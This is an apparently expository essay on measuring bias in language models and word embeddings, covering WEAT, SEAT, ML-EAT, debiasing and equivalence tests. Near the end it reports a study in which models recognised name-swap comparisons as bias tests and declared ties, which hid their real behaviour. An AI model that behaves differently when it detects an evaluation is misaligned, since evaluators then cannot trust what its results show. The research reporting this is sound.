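These invented models show what different values can mean:

| Model | Errors in "who" sentences | Errors in "that" sentences | Score |
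|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Often wrong, equally in both directions | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Leans towards "that" | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Always chooses "that" | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A score of zero can therefore mean that the model makes no errors or that it makes equal numbers of both kinds. Reporting the two error rates separately would distinguish these cases.

Even a model without errors would still use speciesist language, because the score counts each book's own wording as correct. Excluding "human", the parser found about 131,600 cases of "that" or "which" in Books3 and about 45,300 of "who", "whose" or "whom". A model that reproduced this usage exactly would refer to animals as things almost three-quarters of the time and still score zero.

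As expected, all four models had a negative score for "human" and positive scores for "chicken" and "turkey". The positive scores for "dog" and "cat" in BERT and RoBERTa were unexpected, especially as "newfoundland" and "persian" had negative scores in every model. The paper suggests that "dog" and "cat" often refer to the kind of animal in general, whereas the name of a breed refers to an individual. But "persian" can also refer to a person, as can "molly" and "robin", and all three are among the six names with the lowest scores in RoBERTa.

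The study then compared the scores with the models' training text by calculating, for each name, how often the pronoun in Wikipedia and BookCorpus (a collection of unpublished books) is "that" or "which". Across the names, this frequency correlated with the score at 0.77 for BERT, 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.74 for ALBERT. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in scores that goes along with usage: 59%, 30%, 66% and 55%. RoBERTa's training text also included news and web pages, which may explain its lower figure. The pattern is consistent with a model using the more common pronoun for an animal whenever the rest of the sentence fits either one.

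### The limitation as an argument

In their section on limitations, Takeshita and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate words or concepts that are simply associated with animal names". The reason they give is that all their experiments use a difference between object and human sentences. Their remark can be set out as an argument:

1. A word's score depends only on the gap between its probabilities in the two frames.
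2. Some harmful associations are equally strong in both frames.
3. The score therefore cannot reveal those associations.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The formula for change depends only on the gap, but the filter complicates this slightly. A word's level decides whether it clears the floor, but a higher level has no further effect. The filter also measures how far a change lies from the average change, which need not be zero. If the average were −2 and the standard deviation 1, a word with equal probabilities in both frames would have a z of 2 and stay in the set. Its change would still be zero, so the score would not distinguish a strong association from a weak one.

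The argument also applies to the paper's two comparisons between names, the clustering and the contrast between the animals and "human", because both use only words that passed the filter. Suppose "greedy" had a probability of 0.020 after "pig" and 0.0005 after every other name, in both frames, so that its change was zero for every name. If the average change was also near zero, the filter would remove "greedy" from every set, and neither the tree nor the row for "human" could show that the word is 40 times more likely after "pig".

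The row for "human" is still a useful check on the frame. The authors report that "human" has few of the features they found for animals, and conclude that the sentences themselves did not cause the bias. The lists support this conclusion for "slaughtered" in BERT, which is absent from the top five for "human". For other words, the lists suggest the opposite. "Sarcastic" is among BERT's top five human-sentence words for 37 of the 46 names, including "human", so the frame probably accounts for most of its rise.

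In RoBERTa, "edible" is among the top five object-sentence words for "human". Since people rarely write about humans as food, this suggests that the frame alone can make the word likelier, whatever noun fills it. The 2021 paper has clearer cases. In a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, the words that gained most from the object sentences included "fact", "possibility" and "true", which have little to do with farmed animals but fit well after "It is a ... that is". BERT's predictions depend heavily on wording in other tests too. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) used BERT to fill in properties of 509 nouns. With the pattern "most balloons are ___", the large version had a correct property among its ten likeliest words for 56% of the nouns, but with "a balloon can be ___", it did worse than a simple count of which words most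 often precede the noun.

Oddly, RoBERTa's lists also have "edible" in the top five for "human", "mouse", "molly" and "persian", but not for chicken, cow, duck, pig, sheep or turkey. This does not show that RoBERTa links the word more closely with humans than with pigs, because "edible" may already be fairly likely after "pig" in the human sentences, leaving less room for a rise. It may also rise for pigs, but less than "peeled" and "yielded" do. In the first case, the link between "pig" and "edible" would be a mere association of the kind the authors say they cannot evaluate. The ratios in the lists are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the probabilities could be.

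The premise that some harmful associations are equally strong in both frames is a claim about the models, and the paper offers no direct evidence for it. Two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every association affects the score at least slightly, but the method can still miss associations because the filter removes small and moderate changes. If the average change is zero and the standard deviation is 1, a word must be about seven times as likely in one frame as in the other to stay in the set. If the standard deviation is 2, it must be 50 times as likely. All 15 RoBERTa words in the 2021 list changed by a factor of more than 120. A word that was three times as likely in object sentences would fall far short of such a list, however harmful or common it was.

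Some indirect evidence also suggests that such associations exist. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study by Hagendorff and colleagues, reports that word vectors link farmed animals with "ugly", "primitive" and "hate". Each word has a fixed vector, so no frame is involved, although a masked model need not contain the same links. In RoBERTa, "slaughtered" has a probability of 88 per million in the human sentences about farmed animals. This is far below its level in the object sentences but more than four times the floor, so some of the association may remain when the sentence presents the animal as a person. Without the figure for "human" or "dog" in the same sentences, it is impossible to tell whether the animal's name is responsible.

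The 2021 paper also includes a test with a single frame, which the 2022 paper does not repeat. The test filled the blank in "A cow is ___", and in the same sentence for the other five animals, with each model's ten most likely words. It then replaced the animal's name with "person", so that the name could not affect the rating, and a sentiment program from Google rated the sentences. The program rated more than half of each model's 60 sentences negative, and only seven of BERT's and five of RoBERTa's positive. Because this test subtracts nothing, it can show associations that are the same in every frame. But it did not include "human", "dog" or "cat", so the negative words may come from the animals' names, or they may be what the models put after "A ... is" for many nouns.

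The human sentences are meant to present the animal as a person, but they may also introduce harmful associations. "She is a pig who is ___" is more likely to be an insult to a woman than a respectful description of a pig, and words such as "selfish" and "arrogant" may come from that insult. If so, subtracting the associations found in the human sentences can hide harmful ones that also occur in the object sentences.

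The frame comparison still suits the study's own question about speciesist language, and other kinds of bias are left to future work. Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, later dropped the frames and asked chatbots whether certain acts involving animals are wrong. That test does not measure which words are simply associated with a name either.

### Figures that would show the missing associations

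The paper does not measure how many associations its method missed, but the first step of its own procedure produces the necessary figures. Before any division, there is an average probability for each word after each name in the object sentences, and another in the human sentences. For "pig", a tester could subtract the average log probability of the word across the other names, separately in each frame:

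name gap in frame f = log p(w | pig, f) − average over the other names of log p(w | name, f)

If a word has a large positive gap in both frames, the model links it with pigs however the sentence presents them. The tester would then count how many of these words the filter had removed. If "greedy", "dirty" and "edible" all had large gaps in both frames but were missing from the set for "pig", the published lists would leave out an important part of the bias. If the filter had removed hardly any harmful words of this kind, the limitation would matter little for these models.

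A link that all 46 names share would still cancel out, so the tester would also need figures for non-animal nouns, such as "table" or "car". This would add little work, because the original design needs only 368 sentences for each model (46 names in eight frames), and each sentence yields a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

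## Why a score of zero does not show that bias is absent

A difference-based score can be zero for at least four reasons. The invented examples below use the WEAT with two words per group. As before, s is a word's mean cosine with the pleasant words minus its mean cosine with the unpleasant words. In the first row, every cosine is zero.

| Cause | s of the words in X | s of the words in Y | Mean of X minus mean of Y |
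|---|---|---|---|
| No association | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shared association | −0.30, −0.10 | −0.30, −0.10 | 0 |
| Opposite associations within each set | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0 |
| Association outside the test | 0, 0 (but −0.30 for a name the tester left out) | 0, 0 | 0 |

The final score does not distinguish these cases. If the tester also reports s for each word, readers can see the shared lean and the opposite leans, but not the bias in the omitted name.

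### What a zero would have to mean

Schröder and colleagues set out the condition a bias score must meet for its zero to be trusted. In their setup, each attribute set represents a group, such as male words in A and female words in B. The targets are words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles. They call a word biased if its mean cosine similarity is higher with one group's words than with another's. A set of words is biased if any word in it is, even if the words' biases cancel out on average. A score is "unbiased-trustworthy" if it takes its no-bias value exactly when every word in the set is equally close to every group.

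The WEAT's single-word score s meets this requirement, since it is zero exactly when the two mean cosines are equal. The effect size d does not, and the proof needs only four words. Put t1 and t2 in X, and t3 and t4 in Y. Suppose that t1 has the same s as t3, and t2 the same s as t4. The top of the fraction is then zero:

(s(t1) + s(t2)) − (s(t3) + s(t4)) = 0

If t1 and t2 have different scores, the standard deviation is above zero, so d is exactly 0. It remains to show that two different words can share a score that isn't zero. With one word in each attribute set (a and b) and all vectors of length 1, s(t1) equals s(t3) whenever

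(a − b) · (t1 − t3) = 0

The score d is zero when the line from t1 to t3 is at right angles to the line from a to b. Many pairs of vectors meet this condition while both lie closer to a than to b, so d can be zero for a set that contains biased words.

Here is a case with invented scores, where a positive s means closer to the male words:

| Set | Word | s |
|---|---|---|
| X | engineer | +0.20 |
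| X | nurse | −0.20 |
| Y | pilot | +0.20 |
| Y | secretary | −0.20 |

Both sets have a mean of 0 and the standard deviation is 0.231, so d = 0 / 0.231 = 0. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.83, because five of the six possible divisions have an S of at least zero. Yet all four words are biased. If the tester instead puts "engineer" and "pilot" in X and "nurse" and "secretary" in Y, the same four vectors give d = 0.40 / 0.231 = 1.73.

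A tester who knows the stereotype would sort the words to match it from the start. The WEAT was built for cases where psychologists had already established what to expect. The risk of missing a bias is greater when nobody knows the pattern beforehand. A model might link some animal names in a set with pleasant words and others with unpleasant ones, and the average would hide both associations.

The effect size d can also fail to be 0 when bias is absent. If every word is perfectly neutral, all the scores are equal, so their standard deviation is 0 and d, which is divided by it, is undefined. Schröder and colleagues call this "highly problematic".

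Their requirement is very strict as a standard for models. Two mean cosines are practically never identical, so almost any real set of words would count as biased. It is more useful as a standard for scores, because it shows which scores can be zero despite a large bias. But even a score that meets it can miss an association shared by all the groups, because the definition counts a word as unbiased if it is equally close to every group, however close that is. If "dirty" were very close to the names of two ethnic groups, and equally close to both, such a score would be zero.

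### A direction that misses the bias

One way to stop opposite leans from cancelling is to ignore their sign. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in 2016 with a score called the Direct Bias, which measures how far supposedly neutral words lie along a "gender direction" g in the space of word vectors:

Direct Bias = average over the words of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Because of the absolute value, "engineer" and "nurse" both add to the total. The direction g can be the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". For a more robust estimate, the tester can use the first principal component of several such pairs, which is the direction along which they vary most.

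Schröder and colleagues prove that Direct Bias can also be zero for a biased word, because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates the groups. Their two-dimensional proof can be illustrated with simple numbers. Suppose two male words lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their female counterparts at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The groups are separated horizontally, but the points are more spread out vertically, so the first principal component is vertical. A word at (1, 0) therefore has a Direct Bias of 0, even though its cosine is 0.45 with each female word and −0.45 with each male word. A word at (0, 1) has a mean cosine of zero with each group, but its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum.

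In a version of BERT, the directions for 25 gender pairs, such as "man" and "woman", correlated only weakly with one another. The first principal component mainly reflected two pairs that differed from the rest. Removing those two made it represent the other 23 better.

### Gender that remains after "debiasing"

If the bias lies partly outside the chosen direction, removing that direction will lower the score without removing the bias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested this on two sets of word vectors that other researchers had "debiased". Those researchers had defined a word's gender bias as its projection on the direction from "she" to "he", and by that definition they had greatly reduced it.

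Bolukbasi and colleagues made the Hard-Debiased vectors by editing existing ones. They removed the gender component from every word that isn't gendered by definition, and made these words equally close to both members of pairs like "he" and "she". Zhao and colleagues trained the GN-GloVe vectors from scratch in 2018, using a method that pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which a user can leave out.

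Gonen and Goldberg noticed that these changes leave most similarities between neutral words as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They checked how much gender information this leaves, always using the original vectors to decide which words counted as male-biased or female-biased:

- **Clustering:** They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words like "mother", and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters without telling it about gender.
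- **Neighbours:** They measured the share of male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours, and correlated it with the word's original bias.
- **Prediction:** They trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
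| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Correct predictions | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Random guessing would give about 50% for the clusters and the predictions. Gonen and Goldberg ran three WEAT tests with male and female first names, and all three were still significant at the 5% level in both sets of vectors. In the test with career and family words, the p-value was 0 in Hard-Debiased and 0.000077 in GN-GloVe. The WEAT detected a bias that the gender direction missed, mainly because it used names such as "Amy" and "John" instead of words such as "girl" and "her", which the debiasing had handled well.

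Some of this remaining structure may not be gender bias. The most male-biased words in Hard-Debiased include "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the most female-biased include "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding". Words about sport would probably cluster together even if the vectors contained no gender information. The prediction test has the same weakness, since a classifier can learn topics that correlate with gender.

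Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that screens job applications and has learned to favour men from past decisions. It can do this without the words "he" and "she" if other words in an application are associated closely enough with gender. Their experiments show that word vectors contain such cues, but not that any program uses them.

### Removing more directions

Researchers responded by removing more than one direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier, which separates vectors with a flat boundary, to recognise male-biased and female-biased words. They removed the directions that this classifier relied on, trained a new one on what was left, and repeated the process 35 times. Then they reran Gonen and Goldberg's checks on GloVe vectors:

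| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier tells the genders apart | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The three WEAT tests were no longer significant, with p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761. A tester who ran only these and the linear classifier might have concluded that the gender bias was gone. But a small neural network, whose decision boundaries can be curved, still recovered the words' gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different type of nonlinear classifier, used earlier by Gonen and Goldberg, did no better than chance, so even a tester who looked for nonlinear traces could have missed them.

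Ravfogel and colleagues say they intended to remove only what a linear classifier can find. They also offer an innocent explanation for part of the neighbour result. A word like "chemist" may still have many male-biased neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific professions.

A falling WEAT score may not mean that the method has removed more bias. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds with a single well-chosen projection. The single projection was about as good at stopping linear classifiers, but the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores. Adding projections in random directions after the single projection, or after the first eight rounds, gave results similar to those of the full procedure. The extra improvement therefore probably came from removing dimensions in general, not from removing subtler gender bias.

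*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes existing methods as still vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers and proposes one that removes nonlinear traces gradually. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) reports better results with another method. After that method was applied to BERT's representations of short biographies, classifiers could identify a person's gender only about 56% of the time, roughly the chance level for that dataset, but could still identify the profession about 74% of the time.

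The mathematical guarantee that Simai and colleagues give for their method holds only under ideal conditions, one of which is that gender is statistically independent of everything else worth keeping. Profession doesn't meet that condition, because most nurses are women. They warn that the method is "not a fairness guarantee", and that removing too little can give a false sense of protection.

### The weak results for BERT

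In the studies of debiasing, someone had deliberately lowered the score. The SEAT, which puts the WEAT's words into plain sentences, gave low scores for BERT without any such intervention. May and colleagues also ran each test on the bare words:

| Test on BERT | Effect size, bare words | Effect size, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.22 | 0.62 (significant) |
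| European American / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Male / female names, career / family | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| "Angry black woman" stereotype, names | −0.32 | −0.17 |

May and colleagues conclude that the SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". They add that there was good reason to expect bias in BERT, because it learned from ordinary human writing and nobody had tried to control its biases.

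Comparing flowers with insects is a useful check on the method, because almost any model of English should link flowers with pleasant words more than it links insects with them. The test did not detect this difference when it used bare words, so its failure to detect racial bias with bare words is very weak evidence that the bias is absent. It did detect the difference when it used sentences, which makes the 0.05 result for racial bias with sentences somewhat more informative.

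But in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) ran the same sentence test on the same version of BERT, using May and colleagues' code, and got 1.04 instead of 0.05. Both papers report the same scores for averaged GloVe vectors (0.52) and for a model called ELMo (−0.38), so the difference probably comes from some detail of how each team ran BERT.

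Tan and Celis also changed which vector they tested. May and colleagues had used one vector for the whole sentence, which BERT computes at a marker placed before the first word. Tan and Celis used the vector of the name or attribute word in the sentence. Across six models, they found significant bias with at least one of the two methods in 93 cases. Both methods detected it in 35 cases, only the word's vector in 34, and only the sentence vector in 24. Testing only the sentence vector would have missed 37% of these effects, and testing only the word's vector would have missed 26%. For male and female names with career and family words, the smaller version of BERT had an effect size of −0.74 with the sentence vector and 0.67 with the word's vector.

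Cosine similarity may be part of the problem, as May and colleagues suspected. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five dimensions account for most of the variation in similarity between vectors in models of this kind. Those dimensions seem to encode features such as punctuation and position in the sentence, and do not drive the model's behaviour. A cosine near zero, or a small difference between two cosines, may therefore be weak evidence about meaning.

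*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did show stereotypes when researchers tested its word associations. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that training models to follow human values can strengthen such associations. The trained models were less likely to represent race internally when the context was ambiguous, which probably kept their safeguards from activating.

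### Too few words, or no sizeable difference

May and colleagues are right that a non-significant result does not show that bias is absent. When a test uses few words, such a result may mean only that the measurement was too imprecise to detect a bias. A test can still count against a bias if it uses enough words to rule out any difference above a certain size.

The method for this is equivalence testing, which comes from drug research, where it can show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains it for psychologists. The tester first names the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. An ordinary significance test asks whether the data are surprising if the true difference is zero. An equivalence test asks whether they are surprising if the true difference is as large as Δ, in either direction:

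t_lower = (observed difference + Δ) / standard error

t_upper = (observed difference − Δ) / standard error

If t_lower is high enough and t_upper is low enough, the tester can conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and Δ. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those bounds.

Suppose a tester compares the s scores of two groups of names, which have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group, and has decided beforehand that a difference of 0.05 would matter. The observed difference is 0.01. These figures are invented:

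| Names per group | Standard error | t_lower | t_upper | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.08 to 0.10 | Undecided |
| 200 | 0.01 | 6.0 | −4.0 | −0.01 to 0.03 | No difference as large as 0.05 |

Both results would be non-significant in an ordinary test, but only the larger one is evidence against a sizeable bias. A difference can also be both significant and equivalent if it is clearly above zero but too small to matter.

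Most association tests use word lists that are far too short to show that bias is absent. Lakens calculates that a tester needs 70 observations per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation when the true difference is zero, and 1,713 per group for a tenth of a standard deviation. Gonen and Goldberg's WEAT tests used eight male and eight female names. By Lakens's approximate formula, eight names per group are enough to rule out only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Putting each name into eight sentences, as in the SEAT, produces 64 vectors per group, but they still come from only eight names.

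*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that even a very large test cannot establish that a difference is exactly zero unless it measures the entire population. The tester therefore has to choose a bound, Δ, before seeing the results, because afterwards one can always pick a bound wide enough to include them. Medicine sometimes has a natural choice. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, a change of 9 millimetres is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. It is much harder to say how large a difference between two cosines would have to be to harm anyone.

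An equivalence bound is easier to choose when a test measures decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to judge job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. For rankings, they set the bound at 0.067 positions, the largest disparity in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their first estimate for hiring, 0.03 positions with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.20, was too imprecise to exclude a penalty that large. After they added 12,000 ranked candidates, the interval narrowed to between −0.044 and 0.060, and the equivalence test ruled out a penalty of 0.067. The data for loans and medical cases were still too imprecise for a conclusion.

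Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. This check is stronger than the one with flowers and insects because it shows how small a bias the test can detect.

Vohra and Ravikiran also had models rank four copies of the same application under names associated with different races. The models always declared a tie, but this score of zero is not evidence that they were unbiased, because they also declared a tie when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked, the models usually recognised both kinds of comparison as bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their conclusions about rankings on applications of varying quality, in which the comparison was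 harder to notice.

An equivalence result applies only to the quantity measured. Lakens notes that a different measure might still reveal a meaningful effect, and for difference-based scores, one such measure is the level of each association. If "edible" is equally likely after "pig" and "cow", a tester with thousands of sentences could show that the difference is smaller than any meaningful bound, but the word could still be ten times as likely after either name as after "horse".

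## What a non-zero score leaves undetermined

Because a WEAT score only compares two groups, a score above zero leaves open which way either of them leans. Take a group's lean to be its mean cosine with the pleasant words minus its mean cosine with the unpleasant words. The double difference is 0.10 in all five of these invented models:

| Model | Lean of X | Lean of Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
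| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Only model 4 fits the common reading of a positive score as "X is pleasant and Y is unpleasant". In model 2, both groups are associated more with the pleasant words than with the unpleasant ones, and in model 5 the reverse is true. In model 3, the whole score comes from the comparison group.

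Each lean is also a difference between two cosines. A lean of 0.10 could be 0.15 − 0.05 or 0.60 − 0.50, so the score gives only one equation for four unknown cosines.

Researchers still use the WEAT as supporting evidence in audits of current models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, had six models act as recruiters and found that competitive, dominant wording in a job advertisement lowered the models' recommendation scores for women. They also report WEAT effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 for gender. Effect sizes like these can arise when one target set leans towards male words, when the other leans towards female words, or when both lean the same way by different amounts.

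### A test with three levels

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe designed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test to tell such cases apart, and describe it in *ML-EAT*. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 gives each group an effect size of its own. For a group T and an attribute word a, let u(T, a) be the mean cosine of the group's words with a. Then

d(T) = (mean of u over A − mean of u over B) / (standard deviation of u over all words in A and B)

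The permutation test for this figure shuffles the attribute words, whereas the WEAT's test shuffles the target words. Level 3 gives the four mean cosines and their standard deviations, with nothing subtracted.

At Level 2, a group counts as leaning towards an attribute if the effect is significant and at least 0.2 in size. Each group can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, which makes nine patterns:

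| | Y leans towards A | Y leans towards neither | Y leans towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X leans towards A | A-Uniform | AX-Singular | AB-Divergent |
| X leans towards neither | AY-Singular | Non-Directional | BY-Singular |
| X leans towards B | BA-Divergent | BX-Singular | B-Uniform |

The ten original WEATs on GloVe vectors all have large, significant, positive effect sizes, but they fall into five patterns. The table below shows six of the tests. Asterisks mark significant results, and the last column is the double difference, calculated from the rounded cosines at Level 3.

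| Targets X / Y | Attributes A / B | WEAT effect size | X alone | Y alone | Pattern | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* | AB-Divergent | 0.10 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | A-Uniform | 0.04 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | BY-Singular | 0.16 |
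| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.23* | 0.83* | −0.05 | AX-Singular | 0.04 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 | Non-Directional | 0.02 |
| European American / African American names (32 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | Non-Directional | 0.04 |

Only two of the ten tests are Divergent, and neither is about people. One compares instruments with weapons, and the other compares flowers with insects. Old people's names lean towards the pleasant words, but less than young people's names do. In the test of careers and families, female names lean towards family by 0.14 and male names lean towards career by only 0.02, so nearly all of the score comes from the female names.

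Level 2 can also change how a historical trend is read. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe ran the mathematics and arts test on vectors from English books of each decade. The WEAT effect size fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, as high as in the 1920s. The associations behind the two high scores differ, although the rise looks like the return of an old stereotype. The arts words leaned significantly towards the female terms in the 1920s, but in the 1990s neither that lean (−0.18) nor the lean of mathematics towards the male terms (0.38) was significant.

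In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the WEAT effect size for pictures of White and Black people was 1.05 in favour of White people. When the testers put each attribute word into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", it became −1.20, in favour of Black people. In both tests, pictures of both groups were significantly more associated with the unpleasant words than with the pleasant ones. The word lists alone probably don't explain this, because pictures of flowers were more associated with the pleasant words. Pictures of heavy people were also significantly more associated with the unpleasant words, so the cause may involve pictures of people in general.

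The pattern names have a weakness because they depend on statistical significance. Flowers are classed as leaning towards pleasant words with an effect size of 0.60, but mental illnesses are not classed as leaning towards words for permanence, even though the effect size is larger, at 0.65. The first test has 25 words in each attribute set and the second has only seven. A pattern may therefore be named "neither" because the lists were too short for the effect to reach significance, so the effect sizes and cosines are more informative than the names.

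### How a tiny gap reaches the maximum

The double differences in the table do not consistently increase with the effect sizes. The test of flowers and insects has an effect size of 1.50 and a double difference of 0.09. Another test, of European American and African American names, has almost the same effect size, 1.49, but a double difference of only 0.04.

The reason is the denominator. Let D be the gap between the mean scores of two equally large target sets, and V the average variance of the scores within each set. The mean of each set lies D/2 from the overall mean, so the variance of all the scores together is D²/4 + V. The effect size is therefore

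d = D / √(D²/4 + V)

Since V cannot be negative, d cannot exceed D / (D/2) = 2. It reaches 2 when V is zero, whatever the size of D. If every word in X has a score of 0.001 and every word in Y has a score of −0.001, the gap is 0.002, the standard deviation is 0.001, and d is 2. With eight words in each set, only the original one of the 12,870 possible divisions has an S this high, so the p-value is 0.00008. Scores of 0.3 and −0.3 would give the same d and p-value.

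Schröder and colleagues prove this limit in their Theorem 4, using a standard deviation that divides by the number of words. The worked example with roses and wasps divides by one less than that, which lowers the limit slightly, to 1.73 for four words and 1.94 for sixteen.

The effect size thus measures how consistently the two sets differ relative to the variation within them, not how far apart they are. In an experiment on DistilBERT, Schröder and colleagues compared two selections of job titles. The smaller selection separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly but had the lower effect size. They conclude that the WEAT can confirm a bias but not quantify it, although they accept that a very large difference between two effect sizes is probably meaningful.

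Reporting D alongside d would expose the tiny gaps, but D has no fixed scale either. Schröder and colleagues show that the largest score a word can have equals the distance between the average vectors of the two attribute sets, which varies from model to model. A gap of 0.02 may therefore be large in one model and small in another. Small gaps are also not always harmless. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe regard the WEAT's sensitivity to small differences as a strength, provided readers can see how small the differences are.

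### Attribute words that give opposite verdicts

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, exploited this limit. They put a single word in each of the four sets. A set of one word has no internal variation, so V is zero and the effect size must be 2 or −2. They could then choose the attribute words to get the verdict they wanted:

| Targets | Attributes | Double difference | Effect size | Verdict |
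|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" is more male |
| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog / cat | masculine / feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | "dog" is more male |
| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "dog" is more female |

They report a p-value of 0 for all four associations and call them highly significant. This part of the demonstration depends on how the permutation test treats ties. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, the original division and its reverse. The test's original formula counts only divisions that score higher than the original, and neither does, so the p-value is 0. If ties count, the original division ties with itself, the p-value is 0.5, and none of the four results is significant.

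Longer lists also leave less room for manipulation, and Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe give eight words as the minimum for a set. But "masculine" and "man" both look like reasonable choices, and they led to opposite results. A tester who tries several lists and publishes only one could still get a misleading result, even with eight words in each.

### Common words and rare names

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that differences in word frequency can make a neutral word appear biased, a problem that longer lists do not solve. The cosine divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, and in GloVe and word2vec the length of a vector depends on how common the word is. Suppose that a neutral word has a vector of length 3 and a dot product of 6 with both "she" and "he". If the vectors for "she" and "he" have lengths of 4 and 5, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.50 and 6/15 = 0.40.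 The word then appears to lean towards "she" by 0.10 only because the vectors for "she" and "he" differ in length.

They thought that this would rarely matter for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. But in English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023). Valentini and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly. They shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys the real associations, and trained new vectors on the result. Common words still scored as male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

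Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, deleted sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only 10,000 times, while "she" stayed nearly as common as before. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess".

Both experiments used a score with one subtraction, between female and male words. The WEAT also subtracts one target set's score from the other's, which removes any distortion that affects both sets equally. But the distortion also depends on how common the target words are, so it remains when one group's names are much rarer than the other's.

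van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, found a case of this in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas of the United States. They calculated an anti-Black WEAT score for each area and compared it with the residents' average score on the race IAT. The two correlated at 0.23. After they controlled for how common Black names were in the tweets relative to White names, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

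Van Loon and colleagues argue that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that word vectors tend to place words of similar frequency together. Rare names therefore end up near negative words, so WEAT scores show the most anti-Black bias where few Black people live and Black names are rare. They call the bias they had detected "a complete methodological artifact". This is a little too strong, since a coefficient can be non-significant without being zero, and the one for residential segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12.

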